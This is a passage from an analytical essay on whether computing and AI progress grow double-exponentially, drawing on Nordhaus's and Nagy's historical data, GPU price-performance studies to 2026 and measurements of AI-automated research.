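This criticism of the word "harder" is fair, and the estimate of φ supports it. A value of 0.8 means existing knowledge greatly increases the number of transistors one researcher can add to a chip. But a double exponential would require existing knowledge to help so much that a constant number of researchers could sustain the same percentage growth, and in chips it did not help that much.

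The blog Nintil makes the related point that Bloom and colleagues measure the rising effort needed for steady progress, not stagnation. This matters for forecasts that assume a constant growth rate. If chip density kept doubling every two years until 2100, and this required research effort to keep growing by 6.8% a year, the effort required in 2100 would be about 150 times that of 2026. Such growth would be difficult to sustain with human researchers alone.

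### AI as a researcher

So far, research effort has come from outside the feedback loop. If AI systems do the research, it becomes part of the loop, because better AI increases the amount of research that gets done. Let W now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. Ord describes how recent models treat AI labor as computing power C multiplied by this efficiency, N = CW. The general equation then becomes

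dW/dt = c · C^λ · W^(φ+λ)

The exponent of W has risen from φ to φ + λ. If the sum is above 1, growth is hyperbolic even when computing power stays fixed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives this condition in the equivalent form λ/(1 − φ) > 1. Researchers who model AI progress call the result a "software-only singularity" because it requires no additional chips.

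With the values for chips, φ = 0.8 and λ = 1, the exponent is 1.8, and a quantity that starts with a doubling time of two years reaches infinity after 3.6 years. With the estimate for the whole US economy, φ = −2.4, the exponent is −1.4, and growth is slower than exponential even with full automation. Neither estimate comes from AI software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues of the returns to software research, and concludes that the returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth but that the evidence is not conclusive.

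The equation also assumes that making an AI system more efficient is equivalent to adding researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes earlier models for ignoring the difference between efficiency and capability. Running a million copies of an AI system will not complete a research task that the system is incapable of doing. As long as some essential tasks require people, the number of people can limit the speed of the whole process.

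Ord adds that feedback takes time. In a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers keep Moore's law going and work twice as fast after every doubling of computer speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so computer speed becomes infinite after four years. This works only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. But it may take decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, and months to improve the main training process of an AI model.

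If the generation time has a lower limit, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date, so growth cannot reach infinity, but it can still be extremely fast. Suppose each cycle adds W² to W, a rule that would produce a hyperbola if feedback were instantaneous. Starting from 1, successive cycles give 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The number of digits roughly doubles each cycle, which is double-exponential growth if the cycles are equally long. AI could therefore produce the kind of growth Kurzweil predicted, though by a different mechanism from the one in his equations.

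Ord considers it quite plausible that each cycle will instead multiply W by a constant factor. Growth would then accelerate from one constant rate to a higher one as AI shortened the cycles, continue exponentially at the higher rate once they could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

### Measurements of AI's effect on AI research

Several measurements from 2026 bear on whether this transition has begun. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results, a skill they call experimental research taste. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The AI system under test designs the experiments, and a separate, fixed AI system writes the code and runs them on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing time. Twenty-four human experts also worked on the tasks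 under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task was the baseline.

The main measure is how much computing time a system needs to match a given score. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025 and about every three months after that.

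Jaffe and Sherburn fitted the data as two exponentials with a break between them, so the apparent strong acceleration is a single jump in the growth rate rather than a continuing rise. The models' final scores, regardless of the computing time used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The tasks also have quick feedback and easily verified results, which much real research lacks. However, Opus 5.5 cost only about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts, so it might have done better with an equal budget.

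TasteVal measures how AI progress increases effective research effort in the general equation. It doesn't measure φ, so it can't show whether the extra effort is enough to sustain acceleration. As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, which raised its probability that improvements in research taste alone would lead to runaway growth from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that the three-month doubling time continues and carries over to leading AI companies.

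*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may also be a poor guide to how much research AI systems do, and proposes tracking the automation of AI research and its effects directly. The research organisation METR attempted such an assessment at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and found no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

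Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even if progress has doubled in speed, the increase may not last. In the φ = 0.8 example, suppose AI doubles effective research effort once, after which effort grows at its old rate. The doubling time immediately falls from two years to one, but after a decade it has risen back to 1.5 years. Acceleration continues only if each improvement in AI increases research effort enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvements.

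Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, also credits AI with contributing to the company's recent progress and faster releases. In an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design and train its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

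Faster releases and a major contribution from AI don't necessarily mean that capabilities are growing at a higher rate. In the chip industry, an 18-fold increase in research effort was a major factor in every later doubling of density, yet the doubling time stayed at about two years. AI could likewise do a large share of the research at Google DeepMind without raising the growth rate, if further improvements are becoming harder to find at a similar pace.

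## What the computing record from 1850 to 2006 shows

Computing improved very slowly until the 1940s and extremely fast afterwards, so a single exponential can't describe the whole period from 1850 to 2006. Two studies formally tested for a constant growth rate, and both reject it. But neither finds the steady rise in the growth rate that double-exponential growth requires, and one or two jumps between constant rates explain the record about as well as a steady rise does.

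### Comparing a clerk with a computer

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 computing devices, compared with Kurzweil's 49. Nordhaus's devices range from nineteenth-century calculating machines to the personal computers and supercomputers of 2006. He measures their computing power relative to a clerk working by hand. One unit is the power of a clerk who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

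No single test works for the whole period. The early machines mostly just added, while a modern benchmark may include chess, fluid dynamics and image recognition. Nordhaus therefore joins several measures end to end:

- Up to about 1944, he uses the time a machine takes to add numbers. If it could not multiply, he assumes that its operator multiplied by repeated addition.
- From the 1940s to the 1970s, he relies mainly on a formula by Kenneth Knight, which combines memory, word length (the number of digits a machine handles at once), calculation time and the time for input and output.
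- For later machines, he uses standard test programs, such as the SPEC suite for personal computers.

Machines rated on both an older and a newer measure provide the conversion factors. For example, the VAX 11-780, which by convention runs at one MIPS, has about 150 million times the computing power of a clerk.

Small errors could build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus checked it with a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec that applies to old and new machines alike:

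power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The formula's numerator approximates the information that each operation handles, and the denominator is the average time per operation, with seven additions for every multiplication. A 1.7 GHz Dell computer took 315 seconds for a trillion additions and 60 seconds for 100 billion multiplications. According to the formula, it is 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk, while the chained index gives 410 billion. This comparison checks only the two ends of the chain, so errors in the middle could cancel out by the end and still change the shape of the curve.

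To calculate the cost of computing power, Nordhaus adds operating costs to the yearly cost of owning the machine. He assumes a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year.

### A break in the 1940s and uneven growth afterwards

On this measure, a calculation in 2006 cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost by hand in 1850, adjusted for inflation. Nearly all of that fall came after 1945. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. In 1946, an abacus champion in Tokyo beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan, taking an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers while the operator took 120.

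A statistical test for a change in trend puts the most likely break at 1944, although it can't clearly distinguish that year from nearby years. Nordhaus then estimated a separate rate of cost decline for each decade after 1945. The table compares his rates with the rates Kurzweil's fitted formula gives for the middle of each period.

| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic) | Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Doubling time (years) | Kurzweil's formula (logarithmic) |
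|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | over 100 | 23% (average from 1900) |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 57% | 1.5 | 31% |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 53% | 1.6 | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 44% | 1.9 | 40% |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 24% | 3.2 | 45% |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 110% | 0.9 | 51% |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 84% | 1.1 | 58% |

Logarithmic rates correspond to the constant k in the exponential growth formula, and when growth is fast they are well below the ordinary yearly percentages. Confusing the two would make the study's estimate look as if it had been revised sharply downward. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), the first version of the study, gives average growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, while the 2007 version gives 45% a year since 1945. The earlier figure appears to be an ordinary percentage, because the 2001 abstract equates a one- to five-trillion-fold gain since 1900 with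 "over 30 percent per year", which is right only for ordinary percentages. A logarithmic 45% is an ordinary 57%, so the two versions nearly agree.

The growth rate fell for three decades in a row, to less than half its early postwar level, then more than tripled and then fell again. If growth had been double-exponential, the rate would have risen by the same percentage in every decade. The average for the last three periods (52%) is higher than for the first three (41%), but only because of the jump around 1985.

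Some of these ups and downs may be noise, since only the accelerations in 1945 and 1985 are statistically significant, though the slowdown in 1975 comes close. Nordhaus also fixed the boundaries in advance, ten years apart. Comparing each decade's median device with the next decade's instead gives rates of 39%, 43%, 31%, 29%, 74% and 61%. The slowdown is then milder and starts earlier, but the rate still doesn't rise steadily. Nordhaus could not determine exactly when the slowdown happened or what caused it.

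The timing is also a problem for Kurzweil's explanation that growth speeds up because each new paradigm improves faster than the last. The break in the 1940s fits this well, since relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs all arrived within a few years, but the acceleration around 1985 does not. Nordhaus points out that computers had by then settled on a basic design from 1946 and on microprocessors descended from an Intel chip of 1971. In his figures for each decade, the growth rate was lowest while microprocessors were spreading and then tripled without a change of paradigm.

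### Six series for storage, bandwidth and computing

Nagy and colleagues examined whether the same pattern holds across information technology. They used data that Koh and Magee published in 2006 on storing, sending and processing information. Each of these three functions has one series for performance and one for performance per dollar. The storage data run from punch cards to optical disks, the bandwidth data from single cables to optical fiber, and the computing data from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century.

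Koh and Magee had treated all six trends as roughly exponential and fitted straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Like them, Nagy and colleagues kept only record-setting devices, those better than every earlier device in the data. This suits patchy historical data because it requires only the best device of each period, not a representative sample. But if a period's true record holder is missing, the series is too low at that point, and later growth looks faster than it was.

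Straight-line fits normally assume that errors are independent across data points. That assumption fails in these series because a record well above the trend is likely to be followed by another above it. Nagy and colleagues therefore allowed nearby errors to be correlated, which guards against mistaking a run of unusually good machines for a change in the trend.

Their main curve has a shape parameter, λ:

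y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the level and the speed. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. Growth is slower than exponential if λ is positive and hyperbolic if λ is negative. When λ is negative, the doubling time changes by 0.69 × λ years every year. If λ is −0.1, for example, the doubling time shortens by 25 days each year, so a doubling time of two years would reach zero after 29 years.

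The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series. The curves therefore reach infinity at specific dates, but those dates are too uncertain to be meaningful.

A negative λ shows that doubling times shrank. It does not show that they shrank along a hyperbola, so Nagy and colleagues compared four curves:

| Curve | Doubling time | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | Constant | 4 |
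| Hyperbola | Falls in a straight line to zero | 5 |
| Double exponential | Shrinks steadily, never reaches zero | 5 |
| Two-piece exponential | Constant, with one change | 6 |

Nagy and colleagues estimated the date of the change in the two-piece curve from the data because the investor Steve Jurvetson had warned them that one can support almost any story by choosing where to split a trend.

A curve with more parameters can always fit the data more closely, so the four curves were ranked by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. Despite its heavier penalty, the two-piece exponential beat the hyperbola in five of the six series, all except bandwidth without the cost adjustment. The double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four of the six and came third overall.

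Nagy and colleagues call the comparison "a very close race" and do not rule out that the double exponential will predict best. They could reject only the single exponential, which did worse than both the hyperbola and the two-piece curve in all six series. The test against the two-piece curve probably rejects the single exponential too easily, because the usual p-values don't hold when the date of the break is estimated. The test against the hyperbola doesn't have this problem.

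They also offer a theoretical reason for their main curve. If an innovation needs many separate advances and arrives only when the last is ready, the probability that it has arrived by a given date tends towards one of three standard forms, whatever the details of the individual advances. If a technology's cost is also proportional to how surprising its arrival is at that date, performance follows the equation above. The three forms correspond to negative, zero and positive λ, so the theory allows growth faster than, equal to or slower than exponential, and the support for a negative λ comes only from the data.

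### Jumps or continuous acceleration

Nordhaus agrees with Nagy and colleagues that the record bends upward on a logarithmic plot, but they interpret the bend differently. Nordhaus sees a real break in the 1940s, when computers replaced calculators. Nagy and colleagues do not think their own break dates mark technological revolutions, and they doubt that a two-piece curve is useful for forecasting, since a trend that has changed once may change again.

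Their tests cannot settle this disagreement. The 1944 result comes from comparing a trend with a break to one without, and the trend with a break would also fit better if the data followed a smooth upward curve. Likewise, a sudden break would make a hyperbola fit better than a straight line, so the negative values of λ don't rule out a break.

A worked example shows how closely the two can match. Suppose computing per dollar improved at logarithmic rates of 0.6% a year until 1945, 37% until 1980 and 64% until 2006. The last two figures are Nordhaus's averages for those periods. Between 1900 and 2006 this adds up to about 13 orders of magnitude, with two sudden jumps in the growth rate. Now compare it with a double exponential whose growth rate rises by 3% a year, where t is the number of years since 1900:

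ln(improvement since 1900) = 1.39 · e^(0.03t) − 3.12

The two curves never differ by more than a factor of eight before 2006, while the best single exponential is off by a factor of about 500 at its worst points. The data are therefore easily enough to rule out a constant growth rate, but not to identify the pattern that growth followed instead.

A factor of eight is small compared with the differences between machines. According to Nordhaus, a supercomputer listed at $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell personal computer in 2004. Two years of general progress explain a factor of about three, which leaves a tenfold difference between machines of the same date.

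If the jumps stop and growth stays at 64% after 2006, computing per dollar improves by a further 12 orders of magnitude by 2050. The double exponential predicts an improvement of about 40 orders of magnitude over the same period.

### Tuomi and Kurzweil

The technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the trends people call Moore's law were never regular enough to count as exponential, and seemed regular only because people kept changing what they measured. In his 1965 article, Gordon Moore counted components on the chips with the lowest cost per component. By 1975 he was counting components on the most complex chips. Others later applied the law to processor speed, then to the power of whole computers and finally to the price of computing, usually with a doubling time of 18 months, a figure Moore said he had never given.

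Tuomi plotted the number of transistors on Intel's processors. In the decade after 1971, the number doubled about every 22 months, though irregularly. The doubling time was closer to 33 months after Intel introduced the 80386 in the mid-1980s, and about 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Counts then rose rapidly, largely because Intel began putting more memory on the same chip as the processor. One version of the Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998, and another had 19 million a couple of months later.

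These figures don't fit a constant doubling time, and they fit a steadily shrinking one even less. But over the long run, transistor counts followed Moore's law more closely than Tuomi's claim that it "never was valid" suggests. Doubling every two years from the 2,250 transistors of 1971 gives about 52 million in 2000, and the Pentium 4 of that year had 42 million. Doubling every 18 months would have given about 1.5 billion.

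Kurzweil replied by comparing the computer he had used as a student in 1967 with one he had recently bought, much the same comparison as in his 2005 book. He wrote that neither could have existed if Tuomi were right, and accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology is "flat (i.e., linear)".

Tuomi had not claimed that. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, attribute the disagreement to the word "exponential", which Tuomi used strictly and Kurzweil loosely. Kurzweil's comparison is good evidence of enormous progress, but comparing two machines gives only an average growth rate. A steady exponential, a double exponential and a series of jumps could all pass through the same two points.

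Forecasts depend on the strict meaning of "exponential", so the choice of measure matters. Muehlhauser and Rieber show that processor clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially because manufacturers began putting several processor cores on one chip.

### How measurement can create or hide a bend

Even the date assigned to a chip is partly a matter of choice. Memory chips that held 16 kilobits were available in 1976, but Tuomi notes that their sales volume would justify dating them to 1983. If performance doubles every two years, that seven-year difference is equivalent to an elevenfold change in performance. Most charts of Moore's law do not show how the dates were chosen, so a chartmaker could make an irregular trend look straight by choosing different dates.

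The choice of price index causes larger differences. A personal computer may cost the same as one from five years earlier and do far more, so economists adjust its price for quality. One method follows the price of the same model over time. Another, hedonic pricing, estimates how much buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or processor speed. Tuomi cites a study in which computer processor prices from 1972 to 1984 fell 8.5% a year by the first method and 19.2% by the second.

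By the early 1990s, studies of this kind typically found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 20% to 30% a year. Tuomi incorrectly converts these rates into halving times of 45 and 32 months. A price that falls 20% a year halves in about 37 months, and one that falls 30% halves in about 23. Both are still longer than the commonly cited 18 months.

Different indices can also show differently shaped trends for the same industry. Ernst Berndt and colleagues found that desktop computer prices fell 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% from 1989 to 1994 and 41% from 1994 to 1999, which is a steady upward bend on a logarithmic plot. Nordhaus's rates for roughly the same years were 22%, 74% and 61%, a sudden jump followed by a slight slowdown.

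Estimates of how fast computing costs fell differ partly because they cover different uses of a computer. Nordhaus measures only calculation, and finds that its cost fell 58% a year between 1990 and 2002. The US government's price index for personal computers, which also reflects features such as disk drives, fell 29% a year between 1990 and 2004. In late 2005, the processor in one $809 Dell computer cost $218. But Nordhaus estimates that excluding the other parts would raise the yearly price decline over four decades only from 45% to 48%, so they explain little of the gap. He also attributes part of the gap to the government's method, which tracked component prices rather than how fast the computer performed its tasks.

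The measured growth rate also depends on which performance test is used. For personal computers between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew by 62% a year on Nordhaus's index and 52% on WorldBench, a set of tests from the magazine *PC World*. The difference is almost as large as the apparent slowdown after 1995.

A change in the mix of machines can look like a change in the rate of progress. In Nordhaus's data, the median device of the 1980s was only twice as powerful as that of the 1970s, and it had half as much memory. Engineers could still build large memories, so the likely reason is that the sample shifted from large computers to small ones. That shift would affect measures of raw power more than measures of cost, but it may have contributed to the puzzling slowdown.

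The earliest machines are the hardest to rate. Nordhaus found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considers the data reasonably reliable for only 12, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. The census tabulator of 1890, the kind of machine that Kurzweil's chart starts with, processed about one card every two seconds in a government test. It could count people in categories but could not subtract, multiply or divide, so any figure for its general computing power involves much guesswork.

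Nordhaus and Kurzweil disagree most about the period from 1900 to 1945. Kurzweil's formula has price-performance rising about 25,000-fold, while Nordhaus finds almost no trend. One reason may be that Nordhaus counts the operator's time as a cost. He puts a million units of hand calculation at 278 hours of labor, the time a clerk takes at one unit per second. As long as someone had to key in every number, better machinery could reduce the total cost only so far. Kurzweil's measure, speed per $1,000, has no such limit.

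But errors in the early data are too small to have created the whole bend. If only the starting point of Kurzweil's curve were changed, the machines of 1900 would have to be nearly 100,000 times worse than his formula implies for the mid-1950s level to fall on a straight line. Nordhaus's data show even less progress before 1945, and therefore a sharper bend.

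## Growth rates since 2000 in computing, storage, DNA sequencing and quantum computing

Kurzweil fitted his formula to twentieth-century machines, so the years since 2000 are a fair test of it. For 2026 it predicts about 10¹⁷ calculations per second per $1,000. The AI chips that companies bought at the end of 2025 provided about 10¹⁴, a thousandth as much. Computing has kept improving roughly exponentially, but on most measures it has grown more slowly than in the 1990s, whereas the formula predicted that growth would speed up.

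### The slowdown of the 2000s and 2010s

The formula was reasonably accurate at first. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four long-run datasets and finds that computing power per dollar had recently grown tenfold every 3.5 to 4 years, or by 78% to 93% a year. In one of the four, by Muehlhauser and Rieber, which appears to cover only ordinary processors, it grew by 3.5 orders of magnitude between 2000 and 2014. This is close to the formula's 3.8, although AI Impacts notes that the data seem to fall off sharply in the last few years.

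Other measures show a clear slowdown. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) reports that the cheapest hardware of 2011–2017 improved only tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year. The formula gives 98% a year for 2014.

Graphics processing units (GPUs) did somewhat better. These chips perform many simple calculations in parallel, which made them the standard hardware for AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or grew 32% a year, across 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. The doubling time was 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs of each period and 2.07 years for the models that AI researchers typically used. At the overall rate, speed per dollar rose about 64-fold in those 15 years, while the formula predicts a rise of about 27,000-fold.

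### Nvidia's chips since 2007

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 102 of the data center GPUs that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, released between 2007 and 2025. It fitted a separate exponential to each measure. In the table, the number of bits is how many binary digits the chip uses to represent each number.

| Measure | Yearly growth | Doubling time (years) |
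|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit | 62% | 1.4 |
| Speed, 32-bit | 51% | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 |
| Price at release | 15% | 5.0 |
| Power consumption | 4.6% | 15 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% | 2.5 |
| Memory capacity per dollar | 9.0% | 8.0 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 7.8% | 9.2 |

Chips became much faster but also more expensive, so speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed. The price data are the weakest part of the study. Nvidia rarely publishes official prices for its best chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis. They also didn't adjust prices for inflation. Doing so would add a few percentage points to the per-dollar growth rates.

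Fitting one exponential to each series can't show whether growth was speeding up. But the average rates are far below those the formula requires, which rise from 87% in 2007 to 118% in 2025.

### What buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It divided the total performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by the total amount spent on them, adjusted for inflation, so models that sold more counted more. Studies of this kind usually count every model equally, regardless of sales.

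Performance per dollar grew unevenly. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, because buyers mostly bought the same chip, Nvidia's H100. It then roughly doubled in a year as they switched to the next generation, Blackwell. By my calculation from the quarterly spending data, Blackwell's share of the total rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% at the end of 2025.

These three years include only one change of generation, which is too few to tell whether the underlying growth rate is rising. Even the average rate depends on the method. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, or 40% a year, compared with the fitted 49%.

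Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a slower long-run trend, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or growing 32% a year. This figure and the 49% a year for 2023–2025 measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence that growth has accelerated. On the newer measure, which gives the 49% figure, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 from 2025 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 from 2016. That is also 49% a year, so growth on this measure was no faster in 2023–2025 than over the whole nine years.

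### Lower precision and specialized circuits

Part of the improvement in AI chips comes from making each calculation simpler. A 32-bit number has about seven decimal digits of precision, but AI models work well with much less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the number of calculations a chip can do per second. Common AI formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which increases calculations per second about eightfold, and only two more halvings would reach a single bit.

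Specialized circuits provided another large gain. In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, which multiply small grids of numbers, the main operation in AI models. The first version performed 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. According to Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, moving from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores made chips ten times faster, in addition to the usual improvement over time.

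How researchers treat this jump strongly affects the growth rate they find. Epoch AI tracks ordinary and tensor arithmetic separately and finds that ordinary 16-bit speed grew 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two, arguing that both kinds of circuit compete for space on the same chip, and get 62%. A tenfold jump spread over 18 years is equivalent to about 14% growth a year. Compounded with 36%, that gives 55%, so the jump may explain most of the difference. Combining the two is reasonable for measuring what AI companies could buy, but a forecast based on the combined trend assumes further jumps of this size.

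"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is a more extreme case. In 2024, Nvidia reported a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing over eight years, equivalent to a doubling every 0.8 years. Nvidia compared 16-bit calculations on the P100 with 4-bit calculations on the Blackwell B200. It also counted sparsity, a feature that doubles the theoretical speed by skipping zeros but works only when at least half the numbers in each small group are zero.

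The smaller numbers account for a factor of about four and sparsity for another two. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year instead of 138%. This figure still includes the gain from introducing tensor cores, and it is not adjusted for the rise in prices.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids the problem by counting only 32-bit calculations. This keeps the series consistent but misses much of the improvement that matters for AI. For its 49% estimate, Epoch AI compromises by multiplying the number of calculations per second by the number of bits in each. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both.

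The correction is imperfect when a chip favors one format. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia's B300 performs about 3.1 times as many 4-bit calculations as 8-bit ones, rather than the usual twice as many. Its score in bit-operations is therefore about 1.5 times as high at 4 bits as at 8.

Specialization has also made chips worse at other work. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, but Nvidia's 64-bit performance peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen as the company gave the space on its chips to AI. In 2025, AMD's best GPU was about 63 times faster than Nvidia's at 64-bit calculations. A price-performance index for scientific computing would therefore differ greatly from one for AI.

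Theoretical speed can also exaggerate the gain in useful work. Between 2007 and 2025, the ratio of 16-bit arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth grew by about a third each year. As a result, processors more often have to wait for data, and software that moves a lot of data benefits much less from faster arithmetic.

Theoretical speed can also understate progress. According to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the previous year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The index behind the estimate includes memory and communication between chips.

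### Memory shortages and chip prices in 2026

Memory became scarce and expensive when demand for AI chips was growing fastest. The fast memory attached to the processor is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and according to Epoch AI, it was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. The same manufacturers supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and demand from AI raised the price of that memory too. In an article on Longport, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimates that producing one byte of AI memory takes factory capacity that could produce four bytes of consumer memory. Patel expects this to add about $150 to the cost of an iPhone's memory.

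It's too early to tell whether these prices have changed the trend for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives 49% a year, but its data end in 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. The method might also miss a price increase, since it assigns most chips a single price for the whole period. If Nvidia charged more for an existing Blackwell chip in 2026, the chip's performance per dollar in the index would stay the same.

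A shift towards Google's chips, called TPUs, could have the opposite effect. At the end of 2025, the TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and that their total computing power doubled. If TPUs also take a larger share of spending, average performance per dollar will rise even if no chip improves. However, part of their advantage comes from how the chips are valued, because Epoch AI values TPUs at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of Nvidia's chips includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

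### The formula against the outcome

At the end of 2025, the average AI chip purchase provided 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. Counting each 16-bit calculation as 16 bit-operations, this is about 9 × 10¹³ calculations per second per $1,000. The table compares this with three forecasts for the start of 2026, all beginning at the formula's level for 2000, 2.5 × 10⁹.

| Forecast or outcome | cps per $1,000 |
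|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Constant growth at the formula's rate for 2000 (78% a year) | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Constant growth at the twentieth-century average (39% a year) | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Average AI chip bought at the end of 2025 | 9 × 10¹³ |
| TPU v6e, the best value in the same data | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |

The slowest of the three forecasts is the closest, at about a sixth of the actual figure. The formula's result is more than 1,000 times too high. Growth of 50% a year from the 2000 level would have produced the actual figure.

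This comparison is rough, because the machines of 2000 did not perform 16-bit AI arithmetic. But most of the uncertainties bias it in the formula's favor. Kurzweil's figures for this century already assume cheap neural-network calculations, which are what AI chips specialize in. Counting every bit as a separate calculation would raise the outcome to 1.4 × 10¹⁵, still about 80 times below the formula's prediction. Consumer prices have less than doubled since 2000, so inflation explains only a small part of the gap.

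The average purchase in late 2025 was at the level the formula gives for 2016, so the formula is more than nine years ahead. The gap will widen unless growth speeds up to well over 100% a year.

The 2023 LessWrong post *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* argues that the double exponential still holds. Its curve is an approximate fit by eye to Kurzweil's chart, extended with one recent GPU, the AMD RX 7600, which offers about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second per $1,000. The post considers this on trend, but Kurzweil's published formula gives over 100 times as much for 2023. A shortfall of this size is easy to overlook on a chart that covers more than 20 orders of magnitude.

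The post's main argument is that doubling times of two to three years describe only the GPU era, and that a slowdown near the end of one technology's S-curve is little evidence about how the next will grow. This is possible, and people who predicted the end of progress in computing have often been wrong. But a new technology would now have to make up a shortfall of three orders of magnitude and restore the faster growth rate. The current move from GPUs to chips built only for AI has not come close to this, judging by the 2.5-fold advantage of Google's TPU.

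The post also predicts roughly a 1,000-fold improvement in price-performance between 2023 and 2030, compared with about tenfold under exponential growth. A 1,000-fold improvement would require 2.7-fold growth every year, but price-performance grew 2.5-fold in the nearly three years between early 2023 and the end of 2025. One commenter asked how well the model would have predicted earlier data, which is a good test for any fitted curve, but the author did not provide this test.

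### Kurzweil's current description

Kurzweil now describes the growth of computing as a plain exponential. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he charts the best price-performance from 1939 to 2023 and calls the trend a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. He told Science Friday much the same about the chart behind most of his predictions. His 2001 essay emphasized that the line curved upward.

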